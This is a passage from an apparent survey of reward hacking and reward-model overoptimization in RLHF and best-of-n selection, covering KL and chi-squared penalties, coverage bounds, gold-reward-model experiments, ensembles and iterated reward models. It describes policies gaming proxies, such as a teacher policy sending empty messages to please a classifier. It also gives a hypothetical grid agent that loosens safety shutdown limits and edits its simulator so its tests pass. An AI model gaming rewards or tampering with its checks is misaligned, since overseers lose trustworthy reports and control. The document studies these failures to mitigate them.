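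In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, cannot rule out hacking in general. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, and it can never return. Doubling this chance barely changes the action probabilities but greatly increases the time spent in the bad state.

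The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

They tested these penalties in four simulated control tasks and in RLHF, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength.

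| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

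Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in every task. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions helped in all four control tasks, most clearly in glucose control. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. In RLHF the difference was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, and in the pandemic task KL did better when the penalty covered only states. Choosing the best penalty strength also required knowing the true reward, which developers usually can't measure.

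Later work changes the objective or the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against the least favorable proxy with a given correlation and reports better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions of the objective, where the reward model tends to be more accurate, instead of relying mainly on controlling distance.

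### Coverage: how far away a better policy is

The results so far compare the optimized policy with the base policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close a method can come to some better policy π*, for example one that always answers correctly. Their answer depends on the *coverage coefficient*

C = the average, over outputs y drawn from π*, of π*(y)/π₀(y),

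which equals 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π₀). If correct answers have total probability p under the base policy, and π* produces only these in their original proportions, then C = 1/p. A model that solves a problem one time in five has C = 5, and a model that solves it one time in ten thousand has C = 10,000. This is target rarity in another form, and the closest formal version of a target that lies far from the base distribution.

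Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs for a given prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee falling short of π* by less than about ε√C. More precisely, for any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem with coverage coefficient at most C on which the method falls short by at least ε√C/4.

Average error is a poor measure of how well a proxy scores rare outputs. If one output in ten thousand is correct, a proxy that scores every correct answer as 0 has a mean squared error of just 0.0001, but it is useless for finding correct answers. If half the outputs were correct, a proxy with the same mean squared error could badly misjudge only a tiny fraction of the correct ones.

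The ratio of exploits to correct answers matters here too. In the checker example, the error is 1 on exploits and 0 elsewhere, so ε² is the probability of an exploit, and multiplying it by C = 1/p gives this ratio. A rarer target therefore worsens the limit if the proxy's average error stays the same, but not if the error shrinks in proportion.

#### Why best-of-n needs a limit

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n's shortfall from π* is at most about

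C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, once n is large enough relative to C. The first term covers the risk of not drawing a good enough output. The second covers the proxy's mistakes. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the chosen output is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n.

Drawing more samples reduces the first term and increases the second. Huang and colleagues construct problems where the shortfall does grow with the second term, about as fast as ε√n. For example, if a worthless output has the highest proxy score and a base probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns it 0.1% of the time, and best-of-1,000,000 returns it 63% of the time.

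The bound is tighter if π*(y)/π₀(y) never exceeds C, as is the case for the policy that always answers correctly. The first term then becomes exp(−n/C), and the best n is roughly C · log(1/ε). With ε = 0.001 and constants ignored, a problem that the base policy solves one time in five (C = 5) needs about 35 samples, and the bound on the shortfall is about 0.6 percentage points. For a problem it solves one time in ten thousand (C = 10,000), the estimates rise to about 69,000 samples and 26 points.

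At a fixed average error, a more distant target calls for more optimization and has a lower guaranteed peak. This contradicts the simple expectation that a distant target brings the turning point sooner. But these numbers minimize a worst-case bound, so real turning points may lie elsewhere.

#### A pessimistic alternative

Best-of-n uses a single number to control both how many outputs it examines and how strongly it favors high scores. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims for the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, under a convention that halves the divergence. This policy gives each output the probability

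π₀(y) · max( 0, (proxy reward − λ)/β ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability increases linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty it increases exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy can make an output only about ten times as likely, but the KL policy can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

The method draws samples from the base policy and accepts or rejects them at random to imitate this distribution. With the right β, its shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, the best possible rate. Drawing more samples never breaks this guarantee, though performance can decline if it started out better than guaranteed. The right β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know. For a problem the model solves one time in ten thousand, even estimating C would take tens of thousands of samples and a reliable way to recognize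 correct answers.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of questions, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on elementary mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the gains were similar, at 13.1% and 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that this is because answers were either right or wrong, the case where best-of-n should in theory do well.

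On harder mathematics problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model did no measurable harm, so the difficulty of a task alone does not determine how much harm best-of-n does. Coverage may still play a role, since the reward model's error may have differed between the two sets of problems.

Best-of-n also looks better under other criteria. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n can be optimal when reward error is measured differently and policies are judged by how often their outputs win comparisons.

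Similar results apply to training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences. Without enough pessimism, the guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could reach, because if even one policy wrongly looks good, the optimizer may choose it. The paper shows that KL regularization is too weak to prevent this in general. The guarantee for its chi-squared method, a one-line change to the training method DPO, depends only on how well the data covers the policy one hopes to match.

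### When the base policy is an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an optimized policy close to a base language model doesn't guarantee that it stays close to what people would do, even though the base model learns to imitate human text.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but an imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person. Switching to chi-squared divergence doesn't help, because the imitator's distance from itself is zero by any measure.

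A good imitator can't avoid such mistakes in situations it has never seen, because it has to spread its predictions over many possible behaviors, including some that the person would never show. If it gives probability w to the hypothesis "from now on, this person follows rule R", a policy that follows R has a KL divergence of at most −log w from the imitator. For w = 1/22,000, the bound is 10 nats in total, however long the policy runs.

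Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favors those with short programs. After any event that has never happened before, some policy can earn almost the highest possible reward with a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward sought, not on what the person being imitated would do. More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, which happens extremely slowly.

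To test the idea, they had the language model Mixtral write a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained a policy to play the teacher. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as judged by a small classifier. The policy had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a middling score of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat policy in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat policy in 85%.

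Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

The experiment also suggests why an exploit can be closer to the base policy than honest success. A simple, repetitive hack may need only one unlikely switch in behavior, while solving a hard problem may need many steps that the base policy rarely takes. A per-token KL limit would not capture this difference, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL over an episode.

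The formal result is harder to apply to language models, which are not ideal Bayesian reasoners. The experiment also didn't confirm that the highest-reward policies are generally simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found among its plausible hypotheses and asks for help when these disagree. Limiting the KL divergence from this imitator would also limit the divergence from the trusted person, as long as the correct hypothesis remains among the plausible ones, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator.

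### Objectives over many possible outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to be safe.

They define safety with two reference points. The first is a policy chosen without any information, such as a robot controlled by an untrained network, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective, which is much worse because it may rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, replaces the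 uninformed policy with a simpler reference point, the value of deploying no agent at all.

Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information, D/a. D is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, scaled by the safety threshold. The denominator, a, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over possible environments. If a is small, a designer has to identify many acceptable outcomes, since any one of them may turn out to be impossible.

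Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and a is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so supplying them would take at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far larger.

The paper illustrates the problem with an agent that maintains software for an energy grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both actions, but can't list every such failure in advance.

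The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. Reward models based on language models clearly generalize better than this. A second theorem lets the proxy generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and a becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this probability could remain tiny, because similar outcomes may be possible or impossible together. But if a group is as broad as "the grid keeps running safely", a capable agent could almost always reach it, and the minimum would drop to a few bits. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how broadly a reward model generalizes.

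In another theorem, Marklund and colleagues add a KL penalty towards the best uninformed policies and show that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some penalty strength achieve more true reward than these policies. Together with the first result, this means that light optimization can increase true reward, while unlimited optimization is catastrophic. However, the theorem doesn't locate the turning point or guarantee that every proxy has a useful range. A pretrained language model is also far from uninformed, and developers usually stop training early and freeze the model before deployment. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such frozen systems are safe.

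## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Theory does not predict where the turning point lies, because that depends on how a particular reward model errs on outputs unlike its training data. To find it, researchers need the true reward of every output, and one precise curve requires many thousands of outputs, too many for people to rate. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model's scores as the true reward, and most later experiments use their design.

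### A reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and called it the *gold reward model*. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early language model that follows instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the output with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The base policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n or with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and scored the results with the gold model.

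One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it selected a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. So the scores for a single prompt need not follow the average curve. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rates the pothole answer above the sponge. As they acknowledge, these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

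### Two formulas and their turning points

If rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the true reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore plotted it against d = √KL, where such a relation is a straight line. Their curves bent downwards, and these formulas fitted them:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

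R is the average gold score minus that of the base policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas empirically. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula must fail close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula predicted later training less accurately.

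The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), with a peak of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak of β · exp(α/β − 1).

Under best-of-n, the score reaches its maximum at distance α/(2β); a caption in the paper mistakenly gives this distance as the maximum score. The coefficients in the following table are invented for illustration.

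| Method | α | β | KL at the turning point | Peak gain in true reward | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.20 | 4.0 nats | 0.80 | 16 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.18 | 4.9 nats | 0.89 | 20 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 nats | 1.48 | 403 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.18 | 106 nats | 1.86 | 786 nats |

In the first row, the turning point comes at about 150 samples. Lowering β by a tenth raises the KL at the turning point by about a quarter for best-of-n but nearly doubles it for reinforcement learning, where α/β appears in an exponent. A small error in the fitted coefficients could therefore put the predicted turning point of a training run far from the real one.

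### Equal distances, unequal hacking

Within each of these curves, the gap between proxy and gold score widens as the policy moves away from the base policy. Distance from the base policy is a much less reliable guide to how the gap differs between curves.

Proxy size has the clearest effect. Gao and colleagues could fit their reinforcement learning results with the same α for every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. The formula therefore gives the same true reward for all of them at 1 nat, where log d is zero. With a larger proxy, true reward peaks higher and at a larger KL, so at some distances it is already falling for a policy trained against a small proxy but still rising for one trained against a large proxy.

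More preference data also helped, although the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped, but making four passes over the same data instead of one did not. Aouad and colleagues later found that the height of the peak grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

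The optimization method matters too. Reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and far more before the true reward declined. Best-of-n always searches close to the base policy, but each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the last step, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Thirty nats could therefore be well before the turning point for reinforcement learning and far beyond it for best-of-n. The two methods look more alike when one plots the true reward against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak in the true reward.

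#### A KL penalty as early stopping

If moving far from the initial policy caused hacking, penalizing that distance should make training safer. Gao and colleagues trained the same policy with KL penalties of several strengths and found that its gold score depended only on its KL distance from the initial policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping an unpenalized run at that point. It did not change the peak gold score or the KL at which the score began to fall.

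At a given KL, the penalized policies reached higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two.

A penalty can still be useful, because a developer who cannot measure the true reward does not know when to stop training. But comparing the end of a penalized run with the end of an unpenalized one, as Laidlaw and colleagues do for RLHF, does not show whether the penalty did more than early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO already limits how much the policy changes at each step, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. They did not know why.

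### A policy that starts closer to good answers

The base policy stayed the same in all these comparisons. Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy gave better answers from the start, so high-quality answers were presumably less rare under it. They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results.

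The 6B policy gained less true reward from optimization than the 1.2B policy, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that a larger policy might exploit the proxy faster. The result also doesn't support the rarity claim, which predicts that the larger policy, being closer to the target, hacks less. If anything, hacking made up a larger share of the 6B policy's gain in proxy reward, because its true gain was smaller and the gap was about the same.

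Starting closer to the target could still help a developer who wants a fixed level of quality. In another example with invented numbers, the small policy starts at a true reward of 0 and follows the first row of the table, while the large one starts at 0.5 and has α = 0.6 and β = 0.15. True reward peaks at 4 nats for both policies.

| True reward wanted | KL needed by the small policy | KL needed by the large policy |
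|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 nats | 0.1 nats |
| 1.0 | out of reach (peak 0.8) | 1.4 nats |

True reward peaks at the same optimization pressure for both policies, but the small policy's peak is below 1.0. A developer who keeps optimizing the small policy to reach 1.0 will pass the peak, and its true reward will fall. In this example, a distant target leads to more hacking because the developer applies more pressure, and at equal pressure the distance makes no difference.

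That may be the most sensible reading of the result, but there is little evidence for it. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which they call a brief exploration, and did not measure how often either policy produced good answers or exploits. A larger model may produce both more often, so their ratio might hardly have changed. In that case, the ratio claim would predict the same result.

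Of the experiments in this section, this comparison comes closest to varying target rarity while holding the proxy fixed. Best-of-n data would allow a better test. Researchers could group prompts by how often the base policy reaches a given gold score and compare turning points between groups on which the proxy is equally accurate. This would hold the policy, proxy and method fixed and need no new training.

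### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives

r(y) = β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + a constant,

so every policy implies a reward function for which it would be optimal. DPO and similar methods adjust the policy directly until this implied reward ranks the preferred output in each training pair above the rejected one. The constant cancels when they compare two outputs for the same prompt.

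Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty strengths. They did not have the true reward, so they used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

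The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, for all three methods. Runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL kept growing. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

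Model size had a strong effect here. The 1B model moved further from its base policy than the larger ones under the same penalties, performed worse, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model overoptimized less, and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. These results are consistent with a weaker base policy hacking sooner, which would contradict the policy-size result of Gao and colleagues, but they could also come from a worse implied reward, because the policy is also the proxy in these methods. A larger model starts from a better policy and also learns a better implied reward, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The implied reward may explain the whole difference, since larger proxies moved the turning point outwards when the policy stayed the same.

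Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well summary length alone predicted the implied reward. It predicted the reward better in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. A policy that has moved little may thus rely more on a crude feature than one that has moved far, another reason not to treat a small distance as proof of safety. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimization.

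One proposed explanation is that a preference dataset covers a tiny part of all possible outputs and leaves the policy's behavior on the rest undetermined. This explanation does not involve a reward model scoring unfamiliar outputs. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second and one that favors the second over the first. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of these two answers by the same factor. If the base policy is uniform, the trained policy can achieve this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both almost nothing and putting nearly all the probability on the third answer, which no one has rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods tested shifted substantial probability to outputs outside the data.

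### Averaging several reward models

Larger proxies move the turning point, but they take a lot of compute. An ensemble of small proxies takes less, and an output that exploits one reward model may not exploit the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods are more conservative because one low score reduces the result more than it would reduce the average.

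The base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. A second version of the experiment made a quarter of the preference labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, neither conservative ensemble showed a turning point, with or without wrong labels, though one may exist beyond that range. The simple average showed one when labels were wrong. The conservative ensembles achieved a final true reward up to about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter were wrong.

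The benefit was smaller with PPO, which goes much further from the base policy. Without a KL penalty, PPO still overoptimized the conservative ensembles, though less than single reward models. A small penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped this without noticeably reducing the true reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final true reward. This would be expected if the penalty works like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline probably also stops training before the true reward peaks.

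#### When the members make the same mistake

The members of such an ensemble share the same training data and pretrained model, so they may also share blind spots. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. This gave them ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining, as well as the kind Coste and colleagues had used, whose members shared a pretrained model.

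On data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate. On summarization, for example, the smallest models scored 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining picked the best of the same 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Their disagreement also increased as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from the base distribution.

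Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked best. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models, the summaries they selected beat the base policy's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, the score from a larger evaluator model declined most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. That evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the proxy reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on this data, showed more hacking.

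In some cases every reward model in the ensemble was wrong in the same way. The assistant model began to write about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the human-rated answers were lists. Summaries trained for quality became twice as long, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers. Ensembles did not prevent these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models is a good warning sign near their training data, but not far from it, where all of them may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

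Theory supports this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if the errors of the ensemble members average out to zero, the gap between the true reward and what a perfect proxy would give shrinks like one over the square root of the number of members. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the optimum for the biased average.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned elementary mathematics from evaluators' judgments of its solutions, without access to the correct answers. The researchers could check the solutions against those answers, so the true reward was known without a gold model. An ensemble of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but accuracy still rose at first and then collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. An ensemble can delay the point at which accuracy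 starts to fall, depending on how much its members' errors differ.

### Choosing less greedily among samples

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs as usual, but instead of returning the top scorer it picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(b · proxy reward). A very large b gives ordinary best-of-n, and b = 0 gives the base policy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R,

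KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−bR)) ).

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches bR. With R = 1 and b = 3, the policy can move at most 3 nats from the base policy, while best-of-60,000 moves about 10. Softening therefore limits how far the policy moves, much as a KL penalty does, and with unlimited samples the two methods give the same policy.

In a small experiment, Aminian and colleagues tested softer best-of-n selection on a 1-billion-parameter model answering prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o judging harmlessness. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. Softening was less necessary with a strong reward model. A plot against n can't show whether softening raises the true reward at a given KL or just keeps the policy from passing the KL at which true reward starts to fall. The bound on KL suggests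 that at least part of the benefit comes from stopping at a lower KL.

Their theory also involves rarity. For unlimited samples, their bound on the shortfall from the best possible policy is

√ε · ( √C + √C′ ) + (log C)/b,

where ε measures the proxy's squared error, with extra weight on large errors. C is one divided by the base policy's probability of producing a truly best output, and C′ is the same for outputs with the highest *proxy* score. A rarer target makes this bound worse, as it does the one by Huang and colleagues. Oddly, a rarer exploit does so too, since it increases C′. This is because the bound holds ε fixed, and for a rare output to contribute as much to the average error as a common one, the proxy must overrate it by more. The experiment did not vary either kind of rarity.

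### Refreshing the reward model

The remedies so far leave the proxy's training data where it was, near the base policy. Developers can instead collect new preferences on the outputs of the optimized policy, retrain the reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds with a fresh reward model each time, α and β stay the same, and distances (the square roots of KL) add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

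R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the reward model over k rounds adds βd log k to the predicted true reward, which then peaks at d = k · exp(α/β − 1). Both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs are k times as large as without refreshing, so the KL at the peak is k² times as large. With four rounds and the illustrative coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, that KL would rise from 55 to about 870 nats. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, and they did not test its assumptions.

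Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the true reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero. Refreshing the proxy prevented this early collapse. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL and was higher at most distances. The gains became small after three rounds, whereas the formula would suggest that they keep growing, and some overoptimization remained.

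More data could explain part of the improvement, because the best variant trained each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far, four times as many by the fourth round as in the first. But Wolf and colleagues also tried a variant that used only preferences from the newest 1,000 prompts. It did somewhat worse but also avoided the collapse. This variant had the same amount of data as the first round, and its policy started again from the original base policy, so the policy could move just as far from that base. The main difference was that the reward model had learned from outputs of an already optimized policy. This is the best evidence in these experiments that distance from the reward model's training data matters separately from distance from the base policy, although it rests on only four training runs.

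Rounds were most reliable when each one started from the base policy. When each round continued from where the last had ended, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. This variant most resembles the one in the formula, but it isn't a fair test, because the formula assumes short rounds that end before overoptimization, and these ran for 6,000 steps each, well past the turning point. Starting halfway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

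## How proxies fail away from their training data

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on an optimized policy's outputs helped. This fits the most common explanation of the turning point, an instance of extremal Goodhart in which optimization pushes outputs into regions where nobody has checked the learned proxy.

Protein engineers face the same problem. To find a protein with a property value that nobody has observed, they must search away from the training data, where a learned model is least trustworthy, as Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain in *Is novelty predictable?*. The paper adds that the amount of extrapolation varies, from little for raising a protein's melting point by one degree to a great deal for catalyzing an entirely new reaction.

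Away from its training data, a proxy may become too inaccurate for selecting on it to help. It may also give its highest scores to especially bad outputs, in which case selecting on it does harm.

### Why more data from the same place may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a fitting problem. A reward model can only approximate human preferences, and training finds the approximation that works best on the base policy's outputs. A different approximation would work best on the optimized policy's outputs, and training generally won't find it even with unlimited data from the base policy.

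Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length x in pages and equals x − x²/4. The reward model can represent only straight lines, and its training answers are spread evenly between zero and one page. The best-fitting line is about 0.75x + 0.04.

| Length in pages | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.29 |
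| 4 | 0.00 | 3.04 |

On the training answers, the score is within about 0.04 of the true quality. Quality peaks at two pages, twice the length of the longest training answer, and then falls while the score keeps rising. At the peak, the score is already 0.54 too high, but optimizing it has not yet lowered quality, so a proxy can become inaccurate well before it becomes harmful. A new line fitted to answers of two to three pages has a slope of −0.25, which would push the policy back towards shorter answers.

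Ackermann and colleagues try to get this benefit without new labels by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. In a toy task with a two-dimensional action and a very small reward model, they measured how often the reward model and the true reward agreed on which of two actions from the current policy was better. Agreement fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Some of the fall in agreement may have come from the policy narrowing, because similar actions are harder to rank. But the shift itself also mattered, since retraining with the new weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy and let the policy improve further.

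Their results with language models are weaker evidence for this explanation. In summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, summaries from standard training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by a gold reward model. Three rounds of their method raised this to 73.6%. But to limit noise, they flattened the weights so much that no pair of summaries could count for more than 1.003 times its normal weight. A pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would still count for 0.90 times its normal weight. Such small corrections can hardly have changed what the reward model learned about distant outputs.

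The method also measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the base policy, which lets the policy move further from the base. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. The original reward model therefore remained useful further from the base policy than the usual penalty had allowed.

### A reward that stayed accurate

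In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the proxy kept its accuracy as the policy changed during training. The proxy was a judge model calibrated so that its score could serve as the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, against it for 100 steps and checked the judge's scores for all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward was between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. Answers grew longer, but this did not raise the reward.

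This counts against the idea that any change in the policy soon makes a learned reward exploitable. However, the test applied fairly little optimization pressure. The policy produced answers in groups of eight, and in 57% of groups the answers were all right or all wrong, so those groups gave it almost nothing to learn from. An average can also hide some overrated wrong answers if the judge underrates enough correct ones.

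A reward model's accuracy before policy training can't show how well it will judge the policy's outputs as training changes them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports each reward model's accuracy on the initial policy's outputs and on responses from a public dataset, but neither figure covers what the policy writes later. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track scores during training and look for outputs with unusually high reward but weak independent support.

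When learned rewards fail, their errors are often systematic. For example, the reward model ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues did not prevent longer summaries and extra lists.

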